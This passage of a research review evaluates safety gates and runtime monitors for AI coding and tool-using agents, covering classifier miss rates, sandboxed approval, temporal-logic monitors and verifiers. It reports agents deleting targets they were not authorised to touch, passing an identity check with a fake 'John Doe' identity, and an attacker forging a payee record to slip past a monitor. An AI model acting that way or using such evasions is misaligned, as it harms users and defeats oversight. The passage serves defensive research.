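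Auto mode missed 94.4% of the unauthorised actions when the prompt gave the target's full name, compared with 77.6% for the broadest wording, where the labels are most open to dispute. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts to bulk operations and lets a single, precise deletion through even when the target belongs to someone else. The evidence for this is thin. They write that the confidence intervals for the two rates don't overlap, but the printed intervals do overlap, at 83.3% to 100% and 65.6% to 88.9%. The mix of tasks also changes with the wording, and the trend is weaker within single families. Making the action itself more explicit had no clear effect on the miss rate, which was 80.8% for direct commands and 87.8% for the vaguest remarks.

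A simpler explanation for some of the misses is that the classifier lacked the information to identify the user as Alex. Three of the four wordings of the branch instruction never mention Alex's name. The agent can presumably work out who "my" refers to by inspecting the repository, but auto mode removes tool results from the classifier's input. A command to delete a branch labelled "alice" looks suspicious only to a reader who knows that the user isn't Alice.

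Higher stakes led the classifier to block more actions but did not make it much more accurate. In shared or production settings, the miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while the share of authorised actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

### Actions that never reached the classifier

Some of the 115 misses were not the classifier's errors, because 93 of the 253 actions, or 36.8%, were project edits, which skip the classifier. Separating them gives a fairer picture:

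| | Actions | Unauthorised | Missed | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier | 160 | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Never reached it | 93 | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |
| All | 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 100% and 0% follow from what the gate was designed to cover, since it cannot block what it doesn't review. The 70.3% measures the classifier's judgement on these cases, while the 81.0% measures what an operator relying on auto mode would have experienced in the same test.

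The size of the gap depends on how the test is set up. AmPermBench keeps its records of jobs, services and stored files inside the project folder, so editing a record has the same effect as running a command. Of the 51 unauthorised edits, 49 came from the stored-files family. The exemption for project edits is harder to defend where files in the folder control live systems, as when teams manage servers through configuration files.

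### Why 81% and 17% can both be right

Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions. Within weeks, AmPermBench reported a figure of 81% for the same product, but the two figures measure different things.

One difference is that Anthropic tested only the classifier, while the 81% also includes edits that the classifier never received. The closer comparison is therefore between 17% and 70.3%.

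Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the test cases. Anthropic's came from real work, whereas AmPermBench places authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, often with names that differ by a few letters. The labels also differ, because somebody had objected to every action in Anthropic's set, while AmPermBench counts any action on a target outside the authorised list, even if nobody would have objected.

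Ji and colleagues do not claim that Anthropic's figure is wrong. Both results are consistent with a classifier that often recognises obvious overreach but is poor at identifying which of several similar objects the user meant.

### When people disagree about the right answer

Measuring a false-negative rate requires knowing which actions were unacceptable, but people often disagree about whether an agent has permission to act. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators judged whether an agent should act, ask, request permission or refuse in 156 scenarios. Pairs of annotators chose the same answer in 63% to 69% of cases. Reducing the choice to acting or not acting raised agreement to between 74% and 80%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for the four answers and 0.54 for the two.

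People disagree about purchases even in cases designed to be easy. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) asked 15 annotators how far a shopping agent should go without checking back. In the most favourable cases, the item suited the user, had a normal price, and was in stock and returnable. Even so, annotators withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 labels, and in most of those 37 they wanted the agent to ask for confirmation. The study scores each model against all the annotators' answers rather than a majority verdict. Each annotator's other answers predicted part of the variation, so it reflects stable differences between people as well as carelessness or chance.

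Agreement can be much higher when the test's designers specify the violation in advance. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a human and a language model agreed on 97 of 100 labels for whether an agent had exceeded its permission. In one disputed case, the user had asked the agent to send the dates of some shows to a booking agent. The designers had defined the violation as sending the full export from the user's account, including guest lists and access codes. The agent sent the dates plus the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. Both labellers correctly identified what the agent had sent, but the human considered the extra details unauthorised, while the model classed them as context and cited the designers' narrower definition of the violation.

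This disagreement limits what we can conclude from an error rate. If two careful people disagree on a fifth or a quarter of cases, a classifier that disagrees with one of them as often may be no worse than the other person. Disagreement on that scale wouldn't explain a 70% miss rate, so AmPermBench has found a real weakness. But it would make it hard to interpret a difference between a 10% and a 15% miss rate on such cases.

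### Do ambiguous prompts exaggerate the risk?

One objection to AmPermBench is that its tasks make unauthorised actions unusually likely. More than half of its state-changing actions (142 of 253) were unauthorised, which is surely far above the share in ordinary programming. The branch and job prompts also instruct the agent to act without asking if the workspace gives it enough information, which discourages the question a careful assistant would ask. The 81% figure therefore can't be applied to the number of actions an agent takes in a normal day.

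A gate matters most when a request is unclear. If a user names one branch and the agent deletes that branch, even a gate that approves everything makes the right decision. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined also came from misreading what the user had permitted.

A later study, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), offers some support for the reply. It used 2,208 prompts to test agents that had no gate. It tied each of its 69 task families to a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour, and used hand-written rules to compare the environment before and after each run. In the runs where agents acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% when the request identified one target to 8.6% when it could refer to several. Prompt wording that placed the work on a shared or production system had almost no effect on whether the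 agents acted (65.5% of runs without it, 64.0% with it). These agents mostly guessed, and they guessed about as readily when a mistake would do serious harm. The models included lightweight ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models may behave differently.

The AmPermBench paper warns that these rates don't predict incidents in a deployment with a gate, and that the "minimal scope" of a few tasks is debatable. Neither AmPermBench nor the later study measures what share of dangerous actions in ordinary use come from unclear requests. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier misses 70% of those actions and 17% of all other dangerous actions. If unclear requests account for a tenth of dangerous actions, the overall miss rate is about 22%, and if they account for half, it is about 44%. The objection is right that 81% doesn't estimate ordinary risk, but it doesn't show that ordinary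 risk is small.

The April figures also describe an older version of auto mode. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. This should help with leaks, but the classifier can't tell from it which branches a user meant. Wu and colleagues tested auto mode more recently, in a later version of Claude Code.

### Approval after seeing the consequences

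In October 2026, Wu and colleagues published CAPER, a system that tries out a shell command before approving it. CAPER saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, then runs the command there, records its effects and withholds the output from the agent. A condensed report lists the changed files, attempted network connections and any secret files that the command read. A language model compares this report with the user's task and the conversation. If the model approves the command, CAPER keeps the changes and gives the agent the output; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

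In one task, the user asked the agent to run a database migration with a command that contained hidden code to delete three tables. Auto mode allowed it because the user had asked for exactly that command. CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

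The six competing systems were a rule-based checker, three language models trained to spot unsafe content or actions, a file system that shows the agent its changes and lets it undo them, and auto mode. Each of the 102 tasks with hidden damage, on which CAPER had its large lead, was paired with a harmless version that had the same files, request and command but safe code inside the tool. Auto mode blocked the critical command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the harmless versions, as one would expect of a check that doesn't examine the code inside the tool.

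A further experiment varied what CAPER's approver could see:

| Evidence given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A language model predicted what each command would do by reading the command and the files it referred to. With these predictions, the approver prevented at least as much harm as it did with observation (the difference is four tasks), but it still blocked most of the harmless twins. Observation nearly eliminated those false blocks. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report, and the snapshots added roughly half a second for each approved command.

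These tasks were well suited to CAPER because they left little doubt about permission. The damaged file was always one that the request neither mentioned nor produced. Wu and colleagues dropped 39 candidate tasks in which the damaged files were ones the request dealt with, and these dropped tasks are closer to the problem of Alice's branch.

CAPER's lead was smaller on SABER, a broader set of 682 programming tasks covering various kinds of harm. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with CAPER, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. On data destruction tasks, CAPER did no better than auto mode (14.3% against 13.0%). CAPER also blocked at least one command in 79% of tasks, compared with 49% for auto mode. SABER doesn't include harmless versions of its tasks, so it can't measure how many of those blocks were unnecessary.

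SABER's original rules sometimes mislabeled actions as harmful, for instance by treating a search for the name of a file-transfer program as a transfer. Wu and colleagues corrected such errors, which lowered every system's harm rate by 1 to 3.2 percentage points. They made the corrections after auditing runs from their own experiment, which is a reason for some caution. However, CAPER also had the lowest harm rate under the original rules, at 9.0% against 16.0% for auto mode.

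Observing a command's consequences therefore shows what it does, but not whether the user permitted it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests for permission. It keeps the request, the policy and the effect the same and changes only the evidence of authorisation, such as whether someone has an active grant or has accepted a handover of the work. The same effect is permitted in some versions and forbidden in others, so a report of effects can't distinguish them. SABER presents a related difficulty. In 233 of its tasks, the user explicitly asks for something that the state of the workspace shows to be dangerous, and the approver has to decide whether to follow the request or protect the user from its consequences.

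CAPER's report could show that a command had removed Alice's branch from the repository on Alex's machine, but the approver would still have to guess whether "the stale branches" included Alice's. The report would show less about a deletion on the shared server, because CAPER cuts off network access while it tests a command and would record only an attempt to connect.

Asking Alex would usually settle the matter, and a question about an unclear target is at least easy to answer. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but the rate varied greatly between models. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of all runs, while DeepSeek-v4, in a different agent program, asked in 1.7%. Each question also interrupts the user, and auto mode was meant to reduce interruptions.

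## Written rules checked against the record of actions

Suppose the agent does ask, and Alex names one branch it may delete. Checking that the agent keeps to this answer doesn't require guessing what Alex meant. A short program can record each approval and compare every later deletion with the record.

Computer scientists call this runtime verification, and early work at NASA applied it to spacecraft and rovers. Someone writes a rule in a precise notation, and a tool turns it into a small program, called a monitor, that reads events in order and reports any that break the rule. The monitor can also be placed in front of the agent's tools to block actions that break the rule. It can't prove that future runs will follow the rule, but using it doesn't require knowing how the agent chooses its actions, which is convenient when the agent is a language model.

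### One rule and five events

Take the rule that an agent may delete an object only if someone approved that deletion earlier. Past-time temporal logic is a notation for statements about what has already happened. Its operator "once" makes a statement true if it holds now or held at any earlier event. The rule then becomes:

always, for every object x: delete(x) → once approved(x)

The arrow means that whenever the left side is true, the right side must be true. The words "for every object x" tie each approval to its own object, so approval to delete one branch doesn't allow the agent to delete another.

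The monitor doesn't have to reread the log at every deletion, because "once" can build on its own previous value:

once approved(x) = approved(x) now, or once approved(x) at the previous event

All it needs to store is the set of objects approved so far. In this invented run, Alex's branch is called auth-old and Alice's is called auth-alice:

| Event | Stored set afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
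| 1. Alex approves deleting auth-old | auth-old | no violation |
| 2. The agent lists all branches | auth-old | no violation |
| 3. The agent deletes auth-old | auth-old | no violation |
| 4. The agent issues a command to delete auth-alice | auth-old | violation |
| 5. Alex approves deleting auth-alice | auth-old, auth-alice | no violation |

If the check is a gate, it blocks the command in event 4, and the agent can try again after event 5. If it only raises alarms, Alice's branch is already gone, and the later approval doesn't change the verdict.

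The rule also permits something its writer may not have wanted. Because auth-old stays in the set for good, the agent could delete a new branch that a colleague creates under the same name next month. An expiry time reduces this risk:

always, for every object x: delete(x) → once[0, 24 hours] approved(x)

The monitor now has to store the time of the latest approval for each object. If Alex approves a deletion at 9:00 on Monday, the agent may carry it out at 8:00 on Tuesday but not at 10:00, unless Alex approves it again. The monitor can drop approvals older than 24 hours. A branch created on Monday afternoon would still be at risk. A stricter rule would let each approval cover only one deletion.

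### Rules that come with a response

A verdict has to lead to some action, and AgentSpec, a small language for writing agent rules, lets users choose which. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a condition and a response. Their example concerns an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
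end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent is about to make a transfer, AgentSpec checks whether the recipient is a family member, and if not, it asks the user to approve the payment. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or tell the language model that it has broken a rule and have it reconsider. The trigger can also be the end of the task or a change in the surroundings, such as a car detecting a pedestrian.

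The condition `is_to_family_member` refers to a separate function that a programmer or a language model has to write. Much of the difficulty lies in these functions. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting file deletion by searching the agent's code for a particular delete command, but Python has several other ways to delete a file.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a programming agent with 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 risk categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two of the categories, the agent's code did not contain the flaw the rules check for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, which agrees with the paper's headline figure of over 90%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they judged them harmless. About one alarm in six was therefore unnecessary,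 even though every instruction in the test was meant to be risky.

The test has no ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt normal work. Wang and colleagues also wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they tested, so the 91% is closer to a best case than an estimate for unfamiliar risks.

Their test of an agent controlling a robot arm did include safe tasks. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rule on pouring relies on a list of things that may get wet, so the robot won't water a plant that isn't on it. In a third test, a self-driving system followed the traffic rules in every scenario, using rules from earlier work on those same scenarios.

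Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec adds milliseconds of overhead, far less than the time a language model usually takes to reason. A rule that asks the user for approval also adds the time spent waiting for an answer.

### Estimating the risk of a later violation

AgentSpec's pouring rule takes effect only when the robot is about to pour and is already holding water over the laptop. Dantas and colleagues found that runtime monitoring of agents generally offers guarantees only for single steps or short stretches of a run. *ProbGuard* (2025) instead estimates the probability that a run will break a rule later.

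ProbGuard first reduces each moment of a run to a state, a short description of the facts that matter for safety. From recorded runs it learns how often each state leads to each other state. The result is a discrete-time Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. If P(s, t) is the probability of moving from state s to state t, the probability r(s) of an eventual violation from s is

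r(s) = sum over all t of P(s, t) × r(t)

where r is 1 for a state that breaks the rule and 0 for a safe ending.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot carrying water moves beside a laptop in 20% of recorded cases and otherwise finishes safely. From there, it pours water on the laptop in 30% of cases and finishes safely in the other 70%. The risk of it pouring water on the laptop is therefore 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 when it first picks up the water and 0.3 once it is beside the laptop. A monitor set to intervene at a risk of 0.25 would stop the robot beside the laptop, before it tried to pour, but seven in ten of those interventions would interrupt runs that would have ended safely.

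*ProbGuard* reports improved safety while preserving task performance in two domains, embodied agents (agents that act through a body, such as a household robot) and autonomous driving. In both, a few facts about objects and distances describe much of what matters for safety. It is less clear which facts would describe safety for an agent that answers email, so the results may not apply there. The probabilities are also learned from past behaviour, so if a supplier updates the agent's model, they may be wrong until someone collects new runs.

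### General rules on recorded attacks

The AgentSpec results don't show how well general rules, written without a particular test in mind, can separate attacks from ordinary work. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) examined this by passing recorded agent runs from existing benchmarks through MonPoly, an established program for checking rules like the one about deletions, including rules with time limits.

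Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions, such as a request to pay an attacker, in emails and other material an agent reads. STAC supplied 483 sequences of tool calls that look harmless one by one but end in a harmful step. R-Judge, a set of agent records labelled safe or unsafe, provided a further check.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five rules, each of which requires an approval earlier in the run. The rules cover deletions, switching off protections, payments, sending data out, and changes to devices or settings.

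| Recorded runs | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 1,354 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o runs with no attack | 123 | 36 (29.3%) |
| STAC, attack sequences | 483 | 347 (71.8%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 301 | 71 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe records | 270 | 44 (16.3%) |

In 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the agent broke a rule before the last harmful call, which would have left time to intervene. But the false-positive rate of 29.3% is far too high for a gate, and because it was measured on only 123 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%.

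Kekatos and colleagues don't report precision in live use. If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, the AgentDojo rates would give a precision of about 0.24%, or one real attack in roughly 420 alarms. They recommend the general rules only to choose which runs people review, but at that base rate the rules would be of little use even for that.

The main cause was missing information in the recorded runs. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, so nobody can approve anything the agent proposes. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs contained an approval. The rule "No payment without an earlier approval" therefore prohibited all payments, and a list of forbidden words would have worked as well. In the banking tasks, where paying people is the agent's job, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs.

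STAC has conversations with several user messages, but the user gives permission before the harmful step in only three of its 483 sequences. None of the three benchmarks records the time of each event, so they can't be used to test a rule that an approval expires after 24 hours. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules with time limits on logs they wrote themselves. With a 24-hour limit, MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after the user's consent and rejected one after 48 hours. This confirms that MonPoly handles time correctly but doesn't measure how many real attacks the rule would catch.

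The gap can be filled. τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service test that Advani used, requires agents to ask for confirmation and simulates a customer who can answer. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave explicit permission before the agent made a change. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't measure detection. Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve facts about each event, including its time, the approval it relies on, and the state before and after.

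### Where a payee's name came from

The AgentDojo runs often contained useful information about where the agent found the account it was about to pay. In one legitimate banking run, the agent reads an invoice, looks up past transactions and pays a supplier who appears in them. In an attacked run, it makes the same three calls but pays an account number that appears only in the text of an email.

Kekatos and colleagues therefore replaced the general payment rule with one that flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared in the account data:

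| Rule for banking runs | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment without an earlier approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Any payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |

The second column covers only 25 ordinary banking runs, so the drop is just from 11 to 6. But in 700 ordinary banking runs by various models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. A similar rule for email recipients also reduced false alarms, though by less.

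An attacker who knows about the rule can get around it. Kekatos and colleagues added a single line to each run that named the attacker's account in the format of a genuine record. The monitor then accepted as known 94% of the payees and 99% of the email recipients it had previously flagged. They fixed this by accepting a payee as known only if it came back in response to a lookup the agent had made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and detection and false alarms on the original runs did not change. The fix wouldn't stop an attacker who can forge a lookup or tamper with the bank's own records.

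The two versions of the rule are indistinguishable unless an attacker adapts, so a developer who measured only the original detection and false-positive rates would have had no reason to choose the safer one.

### Why one notation is not enough

Temporal logic expresses order and timing well, but some rules concern the wording of a message or the address it goes to. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) combines two monitors for an agent that repairs computer systems after a failure and reports on the incident.

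Before a destructive repair, the temporal monitor requires an approval within the last six recorded steps and a backup within the last three. It receives a yes-or-no label for whether a report contains a secret, but not the report's text. The content monitor is ordinary code that searches the text for a secret key and compares the destination with a list of permitted sites. It has no information about approvals or backups.

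Ferrando ran both on seven scripted sequences containing 34 requests to use tools, six of them unsafe:

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Temporal only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Content only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Both | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |

When each monitor ran alone, the temporal monitor missed a report to a forbidden address and a mislabeled secret, and the content monitor missed an unapproved repair and one whose approval was too old. Ferrando designed the sequences to include both kinds of problem, so the pair's perfect score in the last row isn't an estimate of how they would perform in use.

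One large program could do both jobs, but keeping them separate lets the temporal monitor work without access to confidential text and keeps each rule short enough to review. Other properties need different methods, such as counting to limit how often an agent may operate a device, or probabilities like ProbGuard's to estimate future risk.

Connecting monitors to an agent can add little delay. In Ferrando's timing tests, the first monitor added about 0.28 milliseconds to a tool call, and eight monitors together added 0.87. These monitors returned an answer immediately without checking anything, so the figures include only the delay from connecting them to the agent.

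### Facts the events leave out

If the events lack a fact that a rule depends on, writing the rule in a different notation does not help. Ferrando states that when two histories look the same to a monitor but require different answers, no monitor limited to the same information can be right about both.

He demonstrates this with a rule that the agent may report on an incident only after someone has approved a report on it. The temporal monitor let an unsafe report through when the incident numbers were removed from the events, because it treated approval for incident A as approval for incident B. It blocked both of the legitimate reports in the test when the approvals themselves were missing.

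Changes to logging can also change what a rule means. The six-step limit on approvals counts only the events that reach the monitor. If an engineer stops recording routine diagnostic steps to save space, an old approval will seem more recent, and the monitor may accept a repair it would have rejected the day before. The text of the rule hasn't changed, so a reviewer who reads only the rule won't find the problem.

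A log should also distinguish what an agent attempted from what it did. Suppose a rule forbids the agent from ever requesting an unapproved deletion. After one such request, the rule stays broken for the rest of the run, even if a gate blocked the deletion. A gate that refuses every action while any rule is broken would then block all further work. The deletion rule from the worked example avoids this because it checks each deletion against the approvals given so far.

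### A correct check of a wrong rule

Kekatos and colleagues checked the STAC sequences with four programs: their own, MonPoly, a version of MonPoly whose method has a machine-checked proof, and DejaVu, which uses a different method. All four flagged the same 347 sequences. Their agreement is strong evidence that they apply the formula correctly, but all four read a list of events prepared by the same script, so none could reveal a mistake in that list.

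A mistake in the script affected the AgentDojo runs. The script recognised approvals by searching tool names for word fragments, including "ack" for "acknowledge", which also appears in "Slack", the name of a workplace chat service. It therefore counted 595 calls that added or removed Slack users as approvals, and each one suppressed every later alarm in its run. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected the list, detection in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. They found and reported the error themselves, and also published a check of the script's categories against hand labels for 54 tools, 47 of which matched exactly.

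A rule can also be correct but too narrow. The 136 STAC sequences that raised no alarm ended in actions outside the five categories, such as a change to a spam filter or a calendar. In most of the unsafe R-Judge records, the harm comes from what the agent says, such as bad advice or private information, which a rule about the order of tool calls can't detect.

Language models can help people write more rules, but they also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules from a few examples. Its rules caught 87% of risky programs and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For the robot arm, the paper's abstract reports that the rules had a precision of 96% but caught only 71% of the hazards. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argues that people shouldn't accept such rules without checking them, because a subtle flaw can undermine the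 guarantee the monitor is supposed to provide.

Unclear authorisation remains a problem too. If Alex approves the deletion of "the stale branches", someone still has to turn those words into a list of branch names before a monitor can use them. If Alice's branch is put on the list by mistake, the monitor will allow its deletion because it checks only whether the branch is listed.

### What happens after a block

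*The Verifier Tax* (2026), by Sah, Sah and colleagues, is the source of the earlier finding that a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions while few tasks ended safely. The study measured how often agents finish a task both correctly and safely when a check can reject their actions. The check, which they call a verifier, was a language model applying written policies, so the results concern blocking in general, and the study didn't test formal monitors.

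Sah and colleagues tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. They compared three setups: an agent working alone, an agent with a planner and a verifier, and the same combination with the company's policy given to the verifier. Each model attempted every task three times in each setup, for a total of 2,970 runs. When the verifier rejected an action, the agent received the reason and could try again, up to three attempts. If the verifier rejected them all, the last one went through anyway, which happened in only 28 runs.

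A run counted as a safe success if the database ended in the right state and an audit script found no violation. Violations included changing an order before verifying the customer's identity, acting without the customer's confirmation, and using invented information.

| Model and domain | Alone: completed | Alone: completed safely | With policy verifier: completed | With policy verifier: completed safely |
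|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier rarely helped agents complete a task safely, but rates of safe completion were already close to zero without it. It also had little effect on overall completion. Among runs with a verifier, agents completed 18.7% of those with a rejection but no tool error, compared with 21.3% of those with neither. These models failed most tasks even without rejections or tool errors, and Sah and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may recover better after being blocked.

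The 94% figure also needs caution because it covers only one model, GPT-OSS-20B, in the retail tasks, and counts each proposed action separately, so blocking three bad proposals in a row counts as three successes. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. At that rate, the verifier would have blocked about 16 violations for each one it let through. Yet the paper reports invented data in 93.7% of this model's retail runs, which implies more than 600 affected runs with a verifier present, while the verifier made only about 2,500 rejections in the whole study. The verifier was probably catching a narrower range of violations than the audit script counted.

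In one retail example, an agent working without a verifier got past the identity check. The customer was reluctant to share personal details and asked for another way to verify who they were. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the test system accepted this, and the agent completed the task under a false identity. In an airline run with a verifier, the verifier blocked a flight change because the agent hadn't identified the customer. The agent then asked for a passport number, or an email address and postcode, and completed the change safely.

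The "verifier tax" in the paper's title is the extra computation. Agents with a planner and verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) as agents working alone. Part of this increase comes from the planner, but the study didn't test a verifier without a planner, so its results don't show how much each one added.

Sah and colleagues suggest replacing some of the verifier's judgement with a program that rejects any identifier the agent hasn't obtained earlier in the session. This closely resembles the rule about known payees, and it should stop the agent from inventing an identifier such as John Doe. They haven't tested whether the agent would then ask the customer for real details or fail the task.

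## Long tasks in which early errors persist

A written rule can stop an agent from inventing an identifier. But an agent can also fail without breaking any rule, by making one early mistake and then working correctly from it. In this invented run, which takes place in June 2026, a manager asks an agent to order enough kettles for another month like May:

| Step | What the agent does | Agent's figure | Correct figure |
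|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for "May sales" and opens the first result, a file from May 2025 | | |
| 2 | Reads the number of kettles sold | 40 | 240 |
| 3 | Subtracts the 10 kettles in stock | 30 | 230 |
| 4 | Orders that number from the supplier | 30 | 230 |
| 5 | Compares the supplier's confirmation with the order | 30 | 230 |

The run has been wrong since step 1, but that step looks like an ordinary search, and each later step follows sensibly from the one before. The agent's own check in step 5 succeeds because both numbers come from the same mistake. An outcome check that calculates the order independently would find the problem, but only after the supplier has the order. It would also show only that 30 is wrong, not that the agent opened the wrong file.

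Some outcome checks miss the damage. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark run in which an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long experiment, but the benchmark scored the run as solved.

### Success on runs of 2 to 32 steps

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026) measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, using 10,664 runs by six open and three commercial models. In three of its four tasks, the agent receives a series of instructions and must keep account balances, track the value of a variable, or edit a short string. In the fourth, ToolQA, the agent uses a tool to follow a hidden chain of nodes. Each node reveals only the next one, so the agent can't plan its route. A simulator scores the runs against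 the correct answers, so no person or language model needs to judge them.

Success on ToolQA fell steeply with length, as these five models show:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

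Seven of the nine models succeeded in every run at 2 steps, but none succeeded in more than 33% of runs at 16. The published rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from 15 runs. Two successes in 15 are compatible with a true rate from 4% to 38%, which makes the ranking at 16 steps nearly meaningless, but the overall decline is too large to be due to chance. Mittal's budget ran out before the 32-step version of this task.

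Some decline would occur even if errors were independent, because the chance of completing n steps without an error would be pⁿ, where p is the probability that each step is correct. At 99% accuracy, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 37%, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that the chance drops below one half at 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that small improvements also compound. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps that can be completed without an error about half the time from 69 to 693.

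Mittal found that this formula fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. However, the projections for longer tasks are hard to trust. Mittal reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success at 8 steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. Averaging separate predictions for each model and task could explain the gap, since the near-perfect combinations would account for most of the average, but Mittal doesn't describe doing this.

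### What happens after the first error

Mittal reports that the first error tends to occur about a third of the way through a run, and that the agent rarely recovers from it. Average accuracy per step falls from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third.

With a constant 6% chance of error at each step, 32-step runs that contain an error would have their first one at around step 12 on average, so the early first error is not in itself evidence of anything unusual. Persistence shows up as lower accuracy after a mistake. If errors were independent, an agent would be as accurate after a mistake as before it.

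The fall from 58% to 44% is harder to interpret because it depends on how the simulator scores a step. Every number in the kettle run is wrong when compared with the correct figures, but steps 2 to 5 are correct if a step only requires the agent to handle the previous result properly. Mittal doesn't specify which method the study used, so the fall could come from old errors carried forward, new mistakes, or both.

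Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of task length from the effect of earlier errors. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as words arrived. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy still fell over the run. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial histories containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone reduces accuracy. Adding errors to the history lowered it further, which is good evidence that past mistakes in the history make new ones more likely.

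Larger models had the same weakness, but Sinha and colleagues found that "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, did not. Most of Mittal's nine models date from 2024 and weren't trained to reason this way, so the effect may be weaker in current agents.

Mittal also found malformed actions, meaning output that software can't parse as a valid action, in 21% of runs. Longer runs are more likely to contain one, but this would be true even if the chance per step stayed the same, because they have more steps.

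Mittal tested whether long conversations cause the decline by shortening the history that the agent could see while keeping the number of instructions the same. Success then fell faster, with each doubling of length multiplying the odds of success by about 0.50, compared with 0.64 with the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters more than the amount of text, and warns operators against cutting an agent's history to save money. The warning is reasonable, but the shortened history also lacked some of the agent's earlier work, so the test can't show that long text is harmless, and the result with error-free histories suggests that it isn't.

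It is hard to tell from the success rates of whole runs whether early errors persist. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), ten models averaged 76.3% success on short tasks and 50.5% on tasks about four times as long. One model, Qwen3 30B, fell to 22.2%, below the 33.0% expected if errors were independent. The paper attributes such gaps to errors that persist, but errors that follow a failure can't explain the gaps, because the run has already failed. Another model failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short tasks and 25% of the longest ones, so the long tasks may have been harder from the start.

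### Recovery in more realistic work

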